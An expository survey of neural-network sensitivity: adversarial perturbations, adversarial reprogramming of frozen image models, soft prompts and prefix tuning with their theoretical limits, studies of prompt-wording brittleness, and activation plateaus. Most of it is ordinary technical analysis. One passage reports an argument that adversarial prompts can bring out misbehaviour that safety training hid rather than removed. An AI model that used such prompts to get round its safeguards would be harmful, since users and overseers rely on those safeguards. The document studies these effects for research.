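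The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition also conflict, at least over what an adversarial perturbation contains. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it contains real evidence for the wrong class that people don't see. According to Gorton and Lewis, it mostly contains unrelated features that overlap with the ones the attacker wants. They explain the mislabelled-training result by arguing that the interfering features are useful, so a network trained on them still learns something about ordinary images. Both explanations could be true of different perturbations, or of parts of the same one. One way to decide between them would be to remove the overlap from a classifier trained on photographs, without changing its data, and attack it again. Removing the overlap eliminated the vulnerability entirely in the toy classifier, but no one has a way to do this in real networks.

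## Learned inputs that give a frozen model a new task

An adversarial attack searches for an input that raises a network's error on its original task. The same search can find an input that makes a frozen network do a new task well, if it lowers the error on that task instead. Model reprogramming does this for images, and soft prompts and prefix tuning do it for text. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats these methods as ways of exploiting a network's sensitivity, so their success would be evidence of that sensitivity. But they could also succeed because the network has already learned most of what the new task needs.

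### Adversarial reprogramming

The method dates from 2018. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and made them do three other tasks. For handwritten digits, the procedure is:

1. Place the 28 × 28 digit in the centre of an empty 299 × 299 image.
2. Fill the space around it with a learned pattern, the program. The program is P = tanh(W ⊙ M), where W holds the learned numbers and M is 0 over the digit and 1 elsewhere. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range of the photographs that the network normally receives.
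3. Run the frozen network, which returns a probability for each of its 1,000 classes.
4. Read the first ten ImageNet classes as the digits 0 to 9.
5. Adjust W by gradient descent to raise the probability of the class that stands for the correct digit, and repeat over the training images.

Every digit image uses the same learned frame, so after training the user only has to add the frame to each image and convert the model's output label into a digit.

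The simplest of the three tasks was counting white squares in a small picture. The class "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. The other two tasks were classifying digits and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. The experimenters also shuffled the pixels of the digits and tested networks with random, untrained weights.

| Task | Accuracy on new images, lowest to highest of six networks |
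|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| Digits, untrained networks | 10.3% to 93.3% |

Except for CIFAR-10, these tasks were easy even in 2018. On CIFAR-10, the reprogrammed networks did about as well as a simple fully connected network trained from scratch. The new finding was that one fixed frame could change what the network computed.

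This requires a nonlinear network. If x is the digit and θ the program, a linear network's output is v·x + u·θ, with fixed weights v and u. The program adds the same amount to the output for every digit, so it can favour one class over another but cannot change how the network processes the digit. In a nonlinear network, a program can switch parts of the network on and off. For example, a unit that outputs max(0, x + θ), with x between 0 and 1, passes x on unchanged when θ = 0 and always outputs 0 when θ = −1.

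An adversarial attack can succeed if the Jacobian has large entries, but reprogramming requires a different kind of sensitivity, in which the Jacobian with respect to the digit changes when the surrounding pattern changes.

### Matching old labels to new ones

Assigning three squares to the class "white shark" works, but it requires more of the program. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing the label mapping, the rule that assigns each new class to an old one. ("Visual prompting" is another name for reprogramming an image model.) Random mapping ignores the network's predictions for the new images. Frequency-based mapping first runs the new images through the network without a program, then assigns each new class to the old class the network predicts most often for it.

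However, the program changes those predictions, so a mapping chosen before training may no longer be the best one afterwards. For a ResNet-18 reprogrammed to recognise flowers, repeating the frequency count after training matched several flower classes to different ImageNet classes. Chen and colleagues therefore alternated between recomputing the mapping with the current program and improving the program under the new mapping. No two flower classes could share an ImageNet class.

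Across 13 tasks, this iterative mapping beat earlier methods, including by 7.9 percentage points on the 102-class flower collection and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. With CLIP, the image-and-caption model, a similar procedure for choosing the text that describes each class added 13.7 points on the flowers and 7.1 on a collection of textures. The iterative mapping often pairs classes that look alike. For example, the network has no class for the spear thistle, but the mapping pairs it with the cardoon, a related plant with a similar colour and shape.

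The network's weights are the same under every mapping, so these gains come from better use of distinctions it already makes, which supports reuse. A good mapping can't explain the nearly perfect accuracy on the counting task, where the mapping was arbitrary, but counting squares may be easy enough that a poor mapping reduces accuracy only slightly. Even with a good mapping, visual prompting does not outperform full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change.

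### One pattern for every image

A single shared pattern has to suit every image in the new task. A pattern over the whole picture may cover the background of one photograph and the object in another. Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, observed that adding a shared pattern can raise the error on some training images even while it lowers the average. They proposed a mask that depends on the image:

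x′ = r(x) + δ ⊙ m(r(x))

Here r enlarges the image to the large frozen network's input size, δ is the shared pattern, and m is a small trained network that sets the pattern's strength at each place and in each colour channel.

The mask makes the method more flexible but its success harder to interpret. A fixed frame cannot process an image, so any recognition has to happen in the frozen network. A trained mask generator takes the image as input and could learn part of the new task itself. Training the same generator in front of an untrained network would help to separate its contribution from the frozen network's.

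### The alignment account

Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, offered a general account of when reprogramming works, after using speech models to classify other kinds of time series. Their idea is that a program should move the new data to where the original data lie in the network's representation space. The new task's expected loss is then at most

ε + 2√K · W₁(z(x_T + δ), z(x_S))

where ε is the network's expected loss on its original task, K is its number of classes, z gives its logits, x_T and x_S are the new and original data, and δ is the program. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points would have to move to turn one cloud of points into the other.

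The bound assumes that a fixed label mapping connects the two tasks, so that the loss on the new task equals the original loss computed on the altered data and translated labels. It also assumes that the program is the best available additive change and that the two datasets are sampled independently.

The Wasserstein distance compares the two clouds without labels, so it would be zero even if thistles landed exactly where roses should be and vice versa. The assumption about labels has to rule out such cases.

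The bound is also loose. With 1,000 classes, the factor 2√K is about 63. The loss is the distance between the network's probability vector and the correct one, which can't exceed √2, so the bound is uninformative once W₁ exceeds about 0.02. Logits for different images commonly differ by several units.

A program tends to reduce this distance simply by succeeding. If it makes the network confidently answer "white shark" for an image of three squares, the logits will resemble those for photographs of white sharks. Alignment at the logits is therefore little more than another measure of success. Measuring alignment in an earlier layer, before training the program, would better test whether the network already has suitable features.

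### Soft prompts and prefixes

Gradient descent can't adjust text tokens by small amounts, but it can adjust embeddings. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) places learned vectors, called a soft prompt, before the embedded text and trains only those vectors. They need not match the embedding of any real token. In the largest version of T5, Google's text-to-text model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A soft prompt of 100 vectors therefore has 409,600 learned numbers, equal to about 0.004% of the model's 11 billion weights.

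On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did clearly worse than full fine-tuning in small T5 models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights they performed about equally. The largest model did well even with a single learned vector. Soft prompts also tended to transfer better than full fine-tuning to data from a different domain, such as questions from school textbooks.

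Prefix tuning inserts learned vectors at every layer, not only at the input. In each layer, attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position, then averages the corresponding values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A prefix supplies extra keys and values. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) applied this method to the text models GPT-2 and BART. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of width 1,024, a prefix of ten positions has 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers, or about 0.14% as many as the model has weights. A small auxiliary network usually generates the vectors during training to keep it stable. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) notes that only the vectors are needed after training.

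Performance improved as prefixes grew to about 200 positions for summarising and ten for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. Learning vectors only at the embedding layer did much worse. This fits the T5 results, since these GPT-2 models had under a billion weights and soft prompts also trailed fine-tuning in T5 models of that size.

### What a prefix can't change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does inside one attention layer. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of attention that position i gives to content token j without a prefix, and let tᵢ be the layer's output there. Add one prefix vector s, and suppose that position i now gives it a share aᵢ of its attention. Then

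A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = aᵢ W s + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

where W is the layer's fixed value matrix. If a position gave three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention, and the prefix takes half, the words now get 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix has only scaled the old output down and added a vector in the fixed direction Ws. Full fine-tuning can change the attention pattern itself.

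Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix tuning scored 0% on the descending task because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

They then trained another small model on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The model had already computed what it needed for all four tasks, and the prefix selected which one it performed.

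A prefix could also combine skills the model had already learned. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a combination absent from its training, but only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

The prefix's failure on the counting task can't be due only to having too few learned values. In a four-layer model, a prefix of 12 positions scored 0%, while LoRA, which trains a small update to the weights, scored 92% with the same number of learned values.

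The restriction is weaker in deeper models, because a prefix changes one layer's output, and that output determines the next layer's attention. However, each new term in that attention depends on only one content token, whereas fine-tuning can change how pairs of tokens match. The failed counting tests suggest that depth doesn't remove the limit in practice, but those tests used small models trained on a handful of tasks, and a large language model has far more skills for a prefix to combine.

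### Why a prefix can still produce any function

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that some transformer can approximate any function from a broad class when given the right prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, then showed that a single attention head is enough if the input is one vector on a sphere. Each prefix vector stores a location pₖ on the sphere and the desired output there, f(pₖ). The head returns

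Σ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩) f(pₖ) / Σ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩)

This is a weighted average of the stored outputs, with most of the weight on the locations nearest to the input x. A larger λ makes the average more local, and a longer prefix adds more stored points. With a large enough λ and a long enough prefix, the same frozen weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The universality proof is consistent with the limit on attention because this head never has to change the relative attention among content tokens. It gives almost all its attention to the prefix. With many prefix vectors, the added term is a mixture whose proportions depend on x, so it is no longer confined to one direction. With enough vectors, the mixture can approximate any continuous function. For a sequence of T tokens, the construction uses T + 2 layers, and the frozen weights already implement the operations that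 combine the tokens.

Trained models don't seem to use this freedom. When Petrov and colleagues examined real prefixes in their earlier paper, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They also think ordinary training is highly unlikely to produce the weights needed for the full sequence construction.

The prefix may also have to be impractically long. For inputs on an eight-dimensional sphere, the length proven to be sufficient grows as the error to the power −378, so halving the error multiplies that length by about 10^114. A better proof might show that a shorter prefix would be enough.

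Other results also depend on specially built networks. The network in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only short prompts because its first layer uses an unusual activation function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. For one attention layer with random weights, they solved a set of linear equations to find vectors that make the layer average stored outputs, much as in the construction above. With probability one, such a soft prompt exists for any function that doesn't vary too abruptly. For functions with bounded slope, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors and d is the dimension of the set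 of inputs. Halving the squared error takes about four times as many vectors when d is 2, but about 2,000 times as many when d is 20.

### Limits on memory and on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues also found small datasets that a single layer can't memorise with any prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, extended this result to layers with several attention heads, under weaker assumptions. In their setting, two inputs differ only before the last token, and the answer comes from that token. The prompt can't change how the last token attends to the earlier ones, so it can't produce most pairs of answers. Hsu and Lai's result that one random layer can approximate nearly any function avoids this problem because its input is a single token.

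Meyer and colleagues also proved that the number of input-output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. They put an upper limit on the number of distinguishable prompts of a given length and compared it with the much larger number of possible sets of answers. The result applies to any transformer, so it is more relevant to real models than theorems about specially constructed networks. They calculated that one such network would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two short examples.

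Meyer and colleagues also claim that memory has a ceiling however long the prompt is, which is correct but of little practical use. The ceiling grows roughly as (2Lr)^d, where L bounds how strongly the model can amplify a change, r is the largest embedding length and d is the embedding dimension. Even if Lr were only 5, a model with 768 dimensions would have a ceiling above 10^768 pairs. They present the ceiling as a formal explanation of why language models get worse with long contexts, but it can't explain failures at the lengths people use.

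Ordinary text is more restrictive than learned vectors because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V possible one-token prompts but V^V ways to assign an answer token to each one-token question. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one learned vector can select any of these assignments. They also found that using each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt produced 24,426 different continuations, whereas varying a single learned vector produced at least 46,812.

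*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task through text prompts whose length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. It also proves that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. This is a worst-case result, and useful prompts are often easy to find.

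They also prove that when the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. Current language models routinely answer different questions about the same long document, so the theorem can't describe their typical behaviour.

### Sensitivity or reuse

Most of these successes are weak evidence that small changes have large effects, because the changes aren't small. The digit program covers 99% of the image and can use the full range of pixel values. Learned prefixes tend to have larger norms than ordinary token embeddings. But Elsayed and colleagues also made a program nearly invisible by restricting it to a small percentage of the pixel range. It still worked, though less accurately, so part of the effect remains when the change is small.

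A network trained to resist adversarial attacks was about as easy to reprogram to classify digits as the ordinary version, reaching 97.52% accuracy compared with 97.53%. If reprogramming relied on the same weakness as adversarial attacks, this training should have made it harder. The comparison is only suggestive, because that early form of adversarial training gave limited protection against attacks computed directly on the network.

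Untrained networks are a better test of reuse because they have no learned abilities to reuse. Five of the six untrained image networks reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on digits. Similarly, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that prefix tuning on a randomly initialised GPT-2 barely beat always guessing the most common label.

But the sixth untrained image network reached 93%, and Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that learned prefixes could work well on small untrained networks. These results and Hsu and Lai's proof show that a network doesn't always need learned abilities to perform a new task. Training probably makes good inputs much easier to find, either because the network has useful features or, as Elsayed and colleagues suggest, because trained weights are better scaled. Repeating the digit test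 with rescaled random weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

Shuffling the digits' pixels destroys every edge and curve but hardly changed accuracy, so the program can't have reused what the network had learned about shapes. The task is also easy, since a plain linear classifier gets about 92% of these digits right, shuffled or not. The trained network may have supplied only a rich, general-purpose mixture of its inputs.

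The case for reuse is stronger for language models. Genewein and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about which training task the model now faces. On this view, a prompt works well when the new task resembles a training task, and some tasks require changing the weights. The sorting experiments fit this view closely. So does the success of a single learned vector in the largest T5 model, since one vector can more easily select an existing ability than add a new one.

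Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts mostly bring out existing abilities, then an adversarial prompt that makes a model misbehave suggests that safety training hid the behaviour without removing it. Their later universality result weakens this inference, because a prompt can in principle create behaviour the model never learned. But this would require prompt lengths or model weights that nobody has found in a real language model.

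## Changes to the wording and format of a prompt

A reliable language model should give the same answer when two prompts ask the same question in different wording or layout. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that models could perform very differently when only features such as casing, spacing and separators changed in prompts that contained solved examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats.

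That figure is the most extreme case, and the model is old. Later studies differ on how much of the effect remains and how much of it came from the way researchers scored the answers.

### Scoring that exaggerates the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 templates, most of which put the same question inside different instructions. The multiple-choice templates also varied the option labels (letters or numbers) and the required form of the answer.

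They scored the multiple-choice answers in two ways. The older method compares the probabilities the model gives to each listed option as the next piece of text, and ignores what the model would actually write. This can go wrong when the template asks for other text before the option. One of the 12 templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows this instruction starts with "I", and the probability of "B" at that point reveals little about which option it would choose. In the second method, another language model reads the whole response and judges whether it matches the correct answer.

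The choice of method had a large effect. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the true range is probably 1.7.) The rankings of the four open models on ARC-Challenge also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

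Two checks provide evidence against the possibility that a lenient judge produced this pattern by accepting any answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer can recognise equivalent expressions, and rankings were about as stable with it as with the judge. Three students also marked a sample of the answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge.

The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat similarly dropped from 14 points to 2 with the judge. This model is from the same family as the one with the 76-point spread, so scoring may account for part of that older result, although the two studies used different prompts and tasks.

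Hua and colleagues' hand-marked sample suggests that templates often affect whether answers are correct, despite their conclusion that the effect is small. The sample covers 50 questions from each benchmark, answered under all 12 templates. The model got 27% of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%.

Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite this, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 270 of them have an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly under each template. Accuracy would typically vary by about 0.8 percentage points from one template to the next. That variation is small enough to ignore when comparing models, but a user who asks a single question can't tell whether it is one of the 270 whose answers may change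 with the template.

### Damage to the question itself

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with six open ones. They made four kinds of change:

- **Damaged words:** typos, split or merged words, missing small words such as "the", and stray spaces.
- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
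- **Added text:** for example, a persona for the model or an emotional appeal.
- **Paraphrase:** a rewording of the question by GPT-4o.

The table gives each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and how many percentage points it lost under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
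| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's score, and the larger models were only slightly less affected. Paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5. The GPT-5 result is odd because the model also lost between 3.5 and 5 points with many unrelated changes, including a persona and extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Such similar losses across unrelated changes may have a cause other than the wording, such as a difference between the runs on unaltered and altered questions.

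At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, which is not a small change. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the question still has the same correct answer and enough information to reach it. By that definition, an automated check of 2,400 altered questions found only five failures, including one where the phrase "greater than" was split. But a person would also make more mistakes if half the words were misspelled, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

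In a programming test, changes to words in the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the misplaced spaces into its code. A program containing "numbe r" instead of "number" doesn't run, even if its logic is correct.

The scoring method also affects these results. Each model had to put its final choice inside a specific tag, and a program read only that tag. When the prompt contained solved examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so the program probably found no readable answer in many of the responses. The study's headline figure of about 21% comes from the 21.6-point loss in the table, which the same problem may have inflated.

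Some of the effect remains when answer extraction isn't a problem. In a separate test of Claude on prompts with typos, missing small words and stray spaces, the experimenters left out questions for which they couldn't extract an answer. Accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, or from 93.0% to 90.6% when Claude reasoned step by step first. The loss was small in both cases, and reasoning reduced it by only 0.4 percentage points.

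### The two studies on one scale

Hua and colleagues mostly alter the instructions around an intact question and measure whether average accuracy changes, while Romanou and colleagues mostly damage the question itself and report the loss from the worst change in each group. The two studies come closest to testing the same thing on paraphrases, where both find little effect on the average for nearly every model.

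The effect of wording can also be measured on individual questions. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the wordings, the variance of its correctness on that question is p(1 − p). This is zero if the wording never matters and highest if the model is right under half of the wordings. The brittleness score in *Brittlebench* is the average of this variance over all questions, divided by the total variance in correctness. It was around half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each prompt was run only once, and some answers may have changed by chance, since even rounding errors can sometimes change what a model writes. These figures are therefore upper limits on the effect of wording.

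The results for hand-marked answers in *Flaw or Artifact?* can be converted to the same scale. The study reports agreement between its 12 templates as Fleiss' kappa (κ), so the brittleness score equals (1 − κ) × 11/12. This gives scores between 19% and 30% on the six benchmarks. The scores come from only 50 questions and one model per benchmark, but they are not far below those for the commercial models in *Brittlebench*, even though *Flaw or Artifact?* made much milder changes to the prompts.

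The studies' data therefore conflict less than their conclusions. Rigid scoring caused most of the large swings in average accuracy, at least on multiple-choice tests, but ordinary rewording still changes whether a model answers correctly on a substantial minority of questions. Both findings concern models from 2025 or earlier.

### Distance between hidden states

Liu and Chu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that language models are sensitive to wording because they separate paraphrases internally, whereas a good classifier would group them together.

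Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to the next token y, usually the letter of the correct option. In the linear approximation, the difference between the two log-probabilities is the gradient at h₀ multiplied by the step from h₀ to h₁. That product equals the length of the gradient times the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine can't exceed 1, so

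|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The difference in probability between two prompts is at most the gradient's length times the distance between their hidden states. If a model gave paraphrases similar hidden states, this bound would be small and the two prompts would give nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the gradient and the distance, at each layer of 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice collections. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the gradient is largest in the early layers and shrinks in later ones, while the distance rises from near 0 to about 70. The distance grows faster than the gradient shrinks, so the upper bound rises with depth, a trend that appeared in all 11 models.

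In ResNet-101, an image network trained on CIFAR-10 for comparison, images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of the four stages, then spread out again in the last.

They also measured how far different edits move the hidden state. Typos usually moved it furthest, followed by errors in spacing, case and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This fits the *Brittlebench* results, in which damaging words did more harm than rewording. A likely reason is that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while these paraphrases replaced only one to three words.

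### Does the bound explain the sensitivity?

The actual difference can be much smaller than the upper bound because it also depends on the angle between the gradient and the step, which the bound leaves out. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70. The bound is then 7, enough for a 1,100-fold change in probability. But Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states have 3,072 dimensions, so if the step pointed in a direction unrelated to the gradient, the typical difference would be √3,072, or about 55, times smaller than the bound, and the probability would change by only about 13%. Measuring the angle would show which case is closer to the truth.

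The bound isn't strictly a bound either, because it ignores the network's curvature. Liu and Chu justify this by assuming that paraphrases have nearby hidden states, but their main finding is that the states end up far apart. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

The rise with depth is also hard to interpret, because the difference in final log-probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from. If the bound held at every layer, the lowest value would be the tightest limit on that difference, and higher values at later layers would add no information about it.

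In the early layers, however, the bound probably leaves out most of the difference between the prompts. The formula uses one vector per prompt, apparently the hidden state at the last token. Many of the templates end with the same word, "Answer:", so their vectors start out nearly identical, while the differences in wording are at earlier positions. Attention then carries those differences to the last token. This process would make the distance start near zero and grow in any model that uses its whole prompt, whether or not the model is unusually sensitive.

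Another problem is that Liu and Chu scaled the ResNet's vectors to length 1 before comparing them but used raw distances for the language models, whose activations typically get much longer with depth. Two vectors at a 10° angle are a distance of 0.9 apart if each has length 5, and 70 apart if each has length 400. The rise to 70 could therefore happen without any change in the angle between paraphrases. This can't be checked because no scaled distances are available for the language models.

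This objection applies to the distance but not to the bound. If a layer's activations all doubled in length and the later layers compensated, the distance would double, the gradient would halve, and their product would stay the same. So longer activations alone can't explain why the bound rises, although information arriving at the last position could.

Whether paraphrases form a cluster depends on how far apart they are compared with different questions. Paraphrases 70 apart would still form a cluster if different questions were 200 apart, so the distance between paraphrases is not enough to show that a model fails to cluster them. Liu and Chu themselves cite a 2025 study by Wu and Varshney which found that language models do cluster inputs from the same task.

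The first of two further pieces of evidence for the mechanism is that, within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. That measure is the share of template pairs where the model answers correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other. This evidence is weak, because each family has only two or three models and a straight line fits any two points.

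The second is an intervention. Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a paraphrase, and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability between the altered run and the paraphrase fell as follows:

| Layer of replacement | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

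This result is close to guaranteed, so it does not prove their claim that distance causes the sensitivity. Copying the hidden states at every position would make the two runs identical from that layer on, and the gap would be zero. The remaining gap suggests that they replaced only some positions, probably just the last, so later layers could still use information from the original prompt at the others. Fewer layers can do this when the replacement happens later, and after the final layer the gap has to be zero.

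The intermediate values still show when the relevant information arrives. Halfway through the network, the replaced state already accounts for 57% of the gap. An experimenter could test whether distance itself matters by moving the hidden state the same distance in other directions and comparing the effects.

The 2.49 gap, about a 12-fold difference in probability, may also partly reflect the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues identified. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end straight after the last option, where the model may write a sentence or a line break next. The probability of the correct letter would then drop even if it were still more probable than the other letters. This could also explain why Liu and Chu found that the template usually accounts for more of the variation in the logits than the question does.

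### Features that irrelevant words activate

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, looked for the effect of wording on individual features instead of whole hidden states. They added one irrelevant word to the end of a question. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult of low, medium or high toxicity. They tested seven models on 900 questions about science, arithmetic and academic subjects, and allowed each model only one token for its answer.

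Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, though not significantly in one. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 45.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 64.7% to 60.3% in GPT-5-nano. Polite words usually lowered it less. In four of the models, more toxic words caused larger drops, but in six of the seven a random word lowered accuracy more than a mildly toxic one, so tone can't fully explain the drops.

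Most of the effect disappeared when the models could answer freely. When they were limited to one token, 24 of the 35 comparisons between a type of added word and the unaltered question showed a significant loss. With free answers, only four did, and Gemini's loss from random words shrank from 13.2 points to 1.7. As in the work on templates, the added words seem to have affected what the model wrote first more often than its final answer.

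Shimgekar and colleagues used transcoders to trace which features contributed to the answer in three small open models. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks with only a few features active at a time. In the examples they list, the most active feature generally matched the added word. "Please" activated a feature for "please" and similar words, "banana" activated one for bananas, and profanity activated one for profanity. The same feature was often the most active for three unrelated questions.

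An irrelevant word adds its own features to the computation, but a model has to represent any word it can read, so the added features alone don't show that the word interferes with the answer. To study this, Shimgekar and colleagues sorted features by how much their activation varied across the added words. They called the most stable quarter "core" features and the most variable quarter "variant" features. On the science questions, a highly toxic word raised the average activation of variant features by 163% and lowered that of core features by 39%. They suggest that such words may redirect the model's computation away from stable reasoning.

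The rise in variant features is partly a result of the method, because they are defined as the features whose activation changes most when the word changes. Influence, the estimated contribution of a feature to the final logits, is a fairer test because it was not used to sort the features. On average, it changed by 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 49% for variant ones. This order matches the prediction, but the differences are small, and the order was reversed on the academic questions.

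Interference between features is still a plausible explanation. If feature directions overlap, as in the superposition account of adversarial images, a strong "banana" feature could slightly shift the scores of unrelated answers. Switching that feature off while leaving the word in the prompt would test this. If the original answer came back, the feature would be a cause of the error. Shimgekar and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

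## Which directions matter inside the network

Experimenters can edit a network's activations directly, changing them in any direction and by any amount, to test which directions the later layers respond to. In most directions, even a fairly large change has little effect.

### Perturbing an activation

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the activation a at an early layer, normally at the last token.
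2. Rotate a by an angle α towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant.
3. Put the rotated activation back and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how far a late layer's activation, or the output probabilities, moved from the original run.

The rotated activation is

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

where u is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. Keeping the length constant separates the effect of direction from the effect of making the activation larger. A rotation by α moves the activation by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, so 10° is a change of 17% and 40° is a change of 68%.

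Most rotated activations don't correspond to any text, because texts produce only separate points in activation space and a rotation passes between them. Small changes to an image can also produce only a limited range of activation changes.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues shows that this limit can matter. They removed every image of one CIFAR-10 class and gave its label to half the images of another class, so the same kind of picture had two labels. Increasing noise in the hidden layers moved predictions from one label to the other, but noise in the pixels or the weights did not do so consistently. However, changing hidden layers directly can produce states that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to those states may reveal little about how it processes real inputs.

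### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel first reported the main evidence against general sensitivity in *Interim research report* (2024). When they rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions, the KL divergence of the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. It did not appear when they started from random vectors instead of activations from real text.

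Some of this flatness comes from measuring the response with KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Its curve therefore starts flat even if the network responds linearly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a step-shaped KL curve even for perturbations to the final layer, just before the logits. When the researchers measured the distance between late activations instead, the plateau became a gentle slope, followed by a steep rise. Real activations still had wider plateaus than random vectors with the same mean and covariance, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole effect.

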